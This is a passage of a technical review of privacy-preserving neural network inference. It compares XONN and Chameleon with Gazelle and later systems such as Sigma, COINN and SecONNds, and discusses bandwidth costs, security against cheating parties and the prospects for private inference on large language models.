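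In the paper's appendix, the binarized MiniONN network without trimming takes 15.07 seconds at 80 percent accuracy and 33.49 seconds at 83 percent. Gazelle's accuracy of 81.61 percent is about halfway between, which suggests XONN would take around 23 seconds to match it. Trimming might cut that by a quarter, as it did for the Fitnet network, to about 18 seconds. If the appendix overstates this network's time as much as it may overstate the Fitnet network's, the trimmed time would be about 13 seconds.

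These rough estimates from the paper's figures put XONN close to Gazelle's 12.9 or 15.48 seconds, so most of XONN's lead over Gazelle on CIFAR-10 seems to come from the choice of network. That choice is fine for a client who cares only about accuracy and waiting time, but Gazelle could have run a thinner network too.

XONN's speed advantage over the older systems is better supported. Even at 33.49 seconds, XONN would be 16 times faster than MiniONN, rather than 93 times, and would still be faster than Chameleon, which took 52.67 seconds.

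### How fast a link XONN needs

Riazi and colleagues tested XONN only on a LAN whose speed they don't report. XONN sent 2,599 megabytes in 5.79 seconds, so the link must have carried at least about 3.6 gigabits per second. On a one-gigabit link like Chameleon's, XONN's transfer alone would take 20.8 seconds, and XONN would be at most 2.5 times as fast as Chameleon on CIFAR-10, down from 9.1 times. It would probably no longer be faster than Gazelle, which sends less than half as much data.

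On the internet, the amount of data matters even more. At 100 megabits per second, XONN's transfer would take about 208 seconds and Gazelle's about 99. That 109-second difference is much larger than the time XONN would save by using a constant number of rounds, which Riazi and colleagues argue is important on links with a long delay. The network that Gazelle ran has only ten layers, so at a tenth of a second per round, even several rounds per layer would add just a few seconds. Samragh and colleagues tested XONN's successor between Amazon cloud sites in the western and eastern United States, where they had about 20 megabytes per second. At that speed, XONN would need 130 seconds per image.

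The server could send most of this data offline, but each set of tables can be used for only one picture, so a clinic would have to store about 2.6 gigabytes for every patient it expected. Riazi and colleagues report only total times, so readers can't tell how short the online phase could be. Gazelle already sends 940 of its 1,236 megabytes offline.

XONN is better suited to small networks. On the largest MNIST network, it sends less than half as much data as Gazelle, so the transfer would take 2.6 seconds instead of 5.6 at 100 megabits per second. Riazi and colleagues also trained networks to diagnose breast cancer, diabetes and liver disease from patient records, with accuracies of 97, 80 and 80 percent respectively. Each took about 80 milliseconds and used at most 0.35 megabytes of traffic. A fourth network detected malaria in cell images with 95 percent accuracy, taking 0.48 seconds and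 using 121 megabytes.

### Parties who cheat

Riazi and colleagues write that a standard method called cut-and-choose can make XONN secure against malicious parties, not only semi-honest ones. They say they know of no practical way to do the same for mixed systems like Gazelle. In cut-and-choose, the server garbles many copies of the circuit. The client has the server open some of them, checks that those are correct, and evaluates the rest.

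They did not build or time this version. They say only that it increases the overhead, and for large networks the increase could be prohibitive. Each copy the client evaluates has its own tables, so ten copies of the CIFAR-10 circuit would total about 26 gigabytes.

Cut-and-choose also checks only the garbled circuit. In the first layer, a cheating client could send two messages that are not a pixel and its negative. The paper's security argument does not cover this case. The parties could move the first layer into the circuit, but would then lose the savings from oblivious transfer.

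In 2020, Koushanfar's group released *TinyGarble2* (Hussain, Li and colleagues), a garbled-circuit tool whose malicious mode needs one oblivious transfer per gate instead of one per input bit. XONN's trimmed CIFAR-10 network has roughly 80 million AND gates, judging by its traffic. Hussain and colleagues timed an ordinary MNIST network at 91 seconds but gave no separate time for the malicious mode, so their results don't show how much a malicious mode would slow XONN.

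### Clients who ask too often

Riazi and colleagues describe three attacks in which a client sends many queries to reconstruct a typical example of a class, estimate the model's parameters, or find out whether a particular record was in the training data. They doubt that limiting queries per client, as MiniONN's developers suggested, would help much, because an attacker can pose as many clients.

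Their own defence is to give the client less information. The three attacks use the network's confidence scores for each class, so the server can round the scores or return only the most likely class. Rounding adds no gates to the garbled circuit, because the server doesn't disclose what the labels for the last few bits mean. Picking the most likely of c classes takes c × (2b + 1) AND gates for b-bit scores, which is 330 gates for ten classes and 16 bits. Riazi and colleagues put the overhead at less than 0.02 percent for their largest MNIST network. They did not try the attacks on a network with this defence, so the paper doesn't show how well it works.

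## What did later research take from them?

Some of the ideas in Chameleon and XONN predate both frameworks, so a later system that resembles one of them may not have drawn on it.

### What was new

In 2010, five years before ABY, Schneider co-wrote TASTY, a compiler that combined homomorphic encryption with garbled circuits. The idea of a helper dates back at least to 1997, when Donald Beaver proposed that outside servers could supply random numbers to parties who want to compute together. Riazi and colleagues adapted Du and Atallah's multiplication protocol so that the helper was needed only in the early stage, and combined these ideas in a system for neural networks.

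Two other groups combined binarized networks with encrypted computation in 2018, before XONN. TAPAS, by Amartya Sanyal and others, used fully homomorphic encryption, and MOBIUS used secret sharing. Samragh and colleagues write that XONN "first noted" the benefits of binarized networks for private inference, although they cite TAPAS. Later in the same paper they narrow the claim to garbled circuits, where XNOR gates are free, and this version is compatible with both precedents.

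DeepSecure had already put whole networks into garbled circuits, so constant rounds were not new either. XONN's distinctive contribution was making the circuits small enough for a network with 21 layers.

### XONN's successors in San Diego

Koushanfar's group soon gave up XONN's constant number of communication rounds. Counting the matches between inputs and weights in XONN takes nearly one AND gate per weight, and each gate requires 256 bits of traffic. Zhang, Samragh and colleagues found in *Scalable Binary Neural Network applications in Oblivious Inference* that the linear layers accounted for 96 to 99 percent of XONN's overhead in four CIFAR-10 networks.

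In 2021, Samragh and colleagues replaced XONN's counting with the oblivious-transfer method that XONN had used only for the first layer. The server multiplies its own share of each activation by the weight locally, so the parties need oblivious transfer only for the client's share.

For example, say the activation is 6, split into 2 for the server and 4 for the client, and the weight is −1. If the client's mask is 9, it offers 9 + 4 = 13 and 9 − 4 = 5. The server takes the 5, which matches its weight, and adds −2 from its own share to get 3. The client's new share is −9, so the two new shares add up to −6, the correct product.

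The weights are the same for every image, so the parties can do the slow part of the oblivious transfers once and reuse the resulting keys. By the formula of Samragh and colleagues, a weight in a typical layer then takes 16 bits of traffic instead of 256. The reported savings are close to that factor of 16. In three of the four networks, the linear layers' traffic fell by a factor of 14 to 15, for example from 2.16 to 0.15 gigabytes. (For the fourth, Zhang and colleagues give a fall from 7.15 to 0.21 gigabytes, but their own breakdown implies about 0.48.)

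The 2021 protocol uses garbled circuits only for the nonlinear steps. Converting between shares and labels adds some traffic in those steps, and the parties now have to exchange messages at every layer, but the time saved still outweighs the added delay. For the network whose linear layers fell to 0.15 gigabytes, total traffic fell from 2.25 to 0.4 gigabytes, which saves about 92 seconds at 20 megabytes per second. Even ten extra rounds for each of its ten linear layers would add only 5 seconds on the same link, given its 50-millisecond delay.

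The resulting protocol closely resembles Chameleon without the helper, using additive shares for the matrix products and a Boolean protocol for the rest. Samragh and colleagues report that it is 2 to 11 times faster than XONN, with the largest gains on wide networks. These times exclude the one-time setup, so a clinic with a single image would benefit less. On malaria detection, a small task, the new protocol took 0.7 seconds on a LAN and sent 80.5 megabytes. XONN had taken 0.48 seconds and sent 121 megabytes, but on a different network and machine.

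The group also changed how it trained the networks. Binarized networks take a long time to train, and XONN needed a separate one for each width. Samragh and colleagues instead trained a single network that contains the narrower versions, adding up the errors at several widths in each training step. The server can then trade accuracy for speed without retraining. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues extended this to any width within a range. Each step trains the narrowest version, the widest and a few random ones in between, and the narrower versions learn to reproduce the widest one's predictions.

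In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues claim speedups of 2 to 12 times over XONN and 3 times over CrypTFlow2, a 2020 system for ordinary networks. Their main text gives 2 to 11 times and about 2 times, respectively, the same figures as in 2021, so the lower numbers are safer to quote.

COINN, which Siam Hussain and others in the group published in 2021, used values of a few bits instead of XONN's one-bit values. Widening a binarized network to recover accuracy adds a lot of traffic, which grows roughly with the square of the width. With oblivious transfer, multiplying by a four-bit weight takes roughly four transfers instead of one, so using a few more bits can add less traffic than widening the network.

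COINN also makes many of the weights in a layer equal, according to *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the group's work that Koushanfar co-wrote. If the weight 5 applies to three inputs, the parties can add the inputs and then multiply once. A search algorithm picks the number of bits and the amount of weight sharing for each layer. Jandali and colleagues report that COINN was 4.7 to 14.4 times faster than the best earlier system and up to 4.7 percent more accurate. It could also run networks with over 100 layers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

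### Helpers after Chameleon

Other researchers have used a third party to run much larger models. In *Sigma*, Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues (2024) ran Llama2-13B, Meta's 13-billion-parameter language model, in 38 seconds on GPUs. Their system relies on a trusted dealer who prepares random material in advance and, as in Chameleon, must not collude with either party.

Sigma's dealer does more than Chameleon's helper. It uses function secret sharing, which splits a whole function, such as the test for a negative number, into two keys. Neither key alone reveals the function, but the results from the two keys add up to the right answer.

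In a simplified example of ReLU, the dealer picks 9 as the mask for the input and 4 as the mask for the output. If the input is −3, both parties see the masked value 6. They use their keys to compute shares of 4, which is ReLU(−3) plus the output mask. They then exchange the shares and continue with the masked value 4. Since neither party knows the masks, neither learns that the input was negative.

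In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) audited 62 systems and put Sigma's keys at 255 to 419 gigabytes per query for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Over a link of 9.4 gigabits per second, 419 gigabytes would take about six minutes to arrive, and the 38 seconds don't include that time because they cover only the online phase.

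Gupta and colleagues do not mention Chameleon when they describe Sigma's dealer. They build on other work on function secret sharing, including Orca, an earlier dealer-based system for image networks. Sigma and Orca both assume a dealer, as Chameleon does, but Beaver had made that assumption two decades before Chameleon, so it is weak evidence of influence.

Sigma, by Gupta and colleagues, supports Chameleon's decision to avoid SecureML's shortcut of having each party truncate its own share. Sigma reports that other researchers have since found this shortcut insecure, and it uses an exact method instead.

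### Ordinary networks without a helper

In Balla's SecONNds, the server computes the linear layers with homomorphic encryption, and the two parties do the comparisons in GMW. They make their own triples using silent oblivious transfer, a newer technique that expands short seeds into very many random transfers with little communication. Silent oblivious transfer takes more computation but removes much of the reason for a helper. SecONNds doesn't use a helper or a specially trained network.

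SecONNds compares two numbers one bit at a time and keeps a running answer. For 32-bit numbers, this takes 63 AND gates and 252 bits of online traffic, compared with 8,192 bits for a garbled circuit with 32 AND gates. The drawback is that the steps must run in sequence. Balla also provides a version with fewer rounds and slightly more traffic.

Balla tested SecONNds on SqueezeNet, a small network for ImageNet photographs. Processing one image took 2.8 seconds with a GPU or 3.6 seconds without one, and required 420 mebibytes of traffic. XONN had sent about six times as much data for a CIFAR-10 image, which has roughly a fiftieth of the pixels. In a survey of earlier frameworks, Balla leaves out Chameleon and XONN and credits MiniONN with the mixed design that later systems followed.

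Private inference is still slow on larger networks. In *Towards Zero Rotation and Beyond*, Cai, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that it usually takes 100 to 400 seconds to process one ImageNet photograph with ResNet-50, a standard network. Their solution, like XONN's, is to redesign the network to suit the cryptography. Homomorphic encryption packs many numbers into one ciphertext, and adding numbers within a ciphertext requires a slow shifting operation called rotation. A network that is efficient in ordinary use may therefore be inefficient under encryption. DenseNet-169, for example, needs 5 percent less arithmetic than ResNet-50 but takes 48 percent longer when encrypted. Their network avoids most rotations and is 9.8 times faster on ImageNet at similar accuracy.

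Garbled circuits still compare well with homomorphic encryption for speed on tiny networks. Cheerla, Ben Othmane and Morozov (2025), in *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques*, ran a two-layer network with three inputs on a single machine. Garbled circuits in TinyGarble2 were 161 times slower than ordinary computation, while homomorphic encryption was over 20,000 times slower. But even with only three inputs, the garbled version sent 3.76 mebibytes.

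### Do the ideas extend to language models?

Jandali and colleagues expect that Chameleon's approach "can be directly extended to LLMs", and they call XONN "an important proof-of-concept" for private inference with low-bit language models. They do not test either framework on a language model.

They argue for Chameleon because matrix products make up most of the work in a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and additive shares handle matrix products efficiently. Matrix products do dominate in ordinary computation, but Das and colleagues find that the nonlinear steps dominate under encryption. One of these steps is softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to one. It needs exponentials and a division, which are much harder to compute on shares than ReLU. Gupta and colleagues had to design new protocols for softmax and similar functions.

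Another problem is that Chameleon's more efficient method of multiplication does not work for attention, the step in which a transformer relates each word to the others. The method requires one party to know one of the factors. Attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the client's text, so the parties hold both factors as shares. They would have to use triples instead.

Later research has kept the general plan, since 19 of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues audited combine homomorphic encryption with interactive protocols. That combination is closer to MiniONN and Gazelle than to Chameleon, though. The word "directly" seems too strong for a method that would need new protocols for the most demanding steps.

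Jandali and colleagues also overstate what XONN achieved. They write that it evaluates linear layers with "near-zero overhead", although Koushanfar's own group had found that these layers make up almost all of XONN's cost. The broader prediction about low-bit models has held up better:

- He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ENSI*, ran a version of BitNet, a language model whose weights are all −1, 0 or +1, under homomorphic encryption. The server can apply such weights by adding and subtracting ciphertexts, without any multiplication. This made the products with the weights 5.8 to 8 times faster than in NEXUS, an earlier system.
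- *Privacy-Preserving Inference for Quantized BERT Models* (2025) describes a method for BERT, an older and smaller language model, with one-bit weights and four-bit activations. Three parties compute on shares and use lookup tables for the nonlinear steps.
- *Fiona* (2026) also applies weights of −1, 0 and +1 to fully homomorphic encryption.

None of these methods runs the model inside a garbled circuit or makes the activations binary, as XONN does. He and colleagues took their low-bit weights from BitNet, which was designed to make ordinary inference more efficient. XONN used the idea earlier, but the current work seems to owe more to BitNet.

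Private inference for large language models is still far from practical. Das and colleagues collected published times for producing one token, which is a word or part of a word, and projected them to a model with 70 billion parameters:

| System | Parties | What the time covers | 7–13 billion parameters | 70 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma | two and a dealer | online phase only | 23–38 s | 115 s |
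| NEXUS | two | average over a batch of 32 | 52 s | 7.6 min |
| PUMA | three | both phases | 164 s | 27 min |
| BumbleBee | two | both phases | 832 s | 2.3 h |

Without encryption, a 70-billion-parameter model takes tens of milliseconds per token. Sigma's projected time excludes the roughly 20 minutes it would take to transfer 1.4 terabytes of keys. NEXUS, which uses only homomorphic encryption, would need about four hours for a single unbatched query.

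Since 2024, the largest conventional model in the audit has been Llama2-13B, and running it required Sigma's dealer. Some researchers have run larger models by encrypting only part of a 70-billion-parameter model, or by using a model that activates only a fraction of its parameters for each token. Private inference without a helper is also getting faster. *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time to run a transformer under homomorphic encryption by 52.8 percent compared with the best earlier system of that kind, and applied its method to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

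It is hard to say which approach is ahead. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 possible pairs of systems and found only one whose published results they could compare directly. In that case, one team had reimplemented the other's system.
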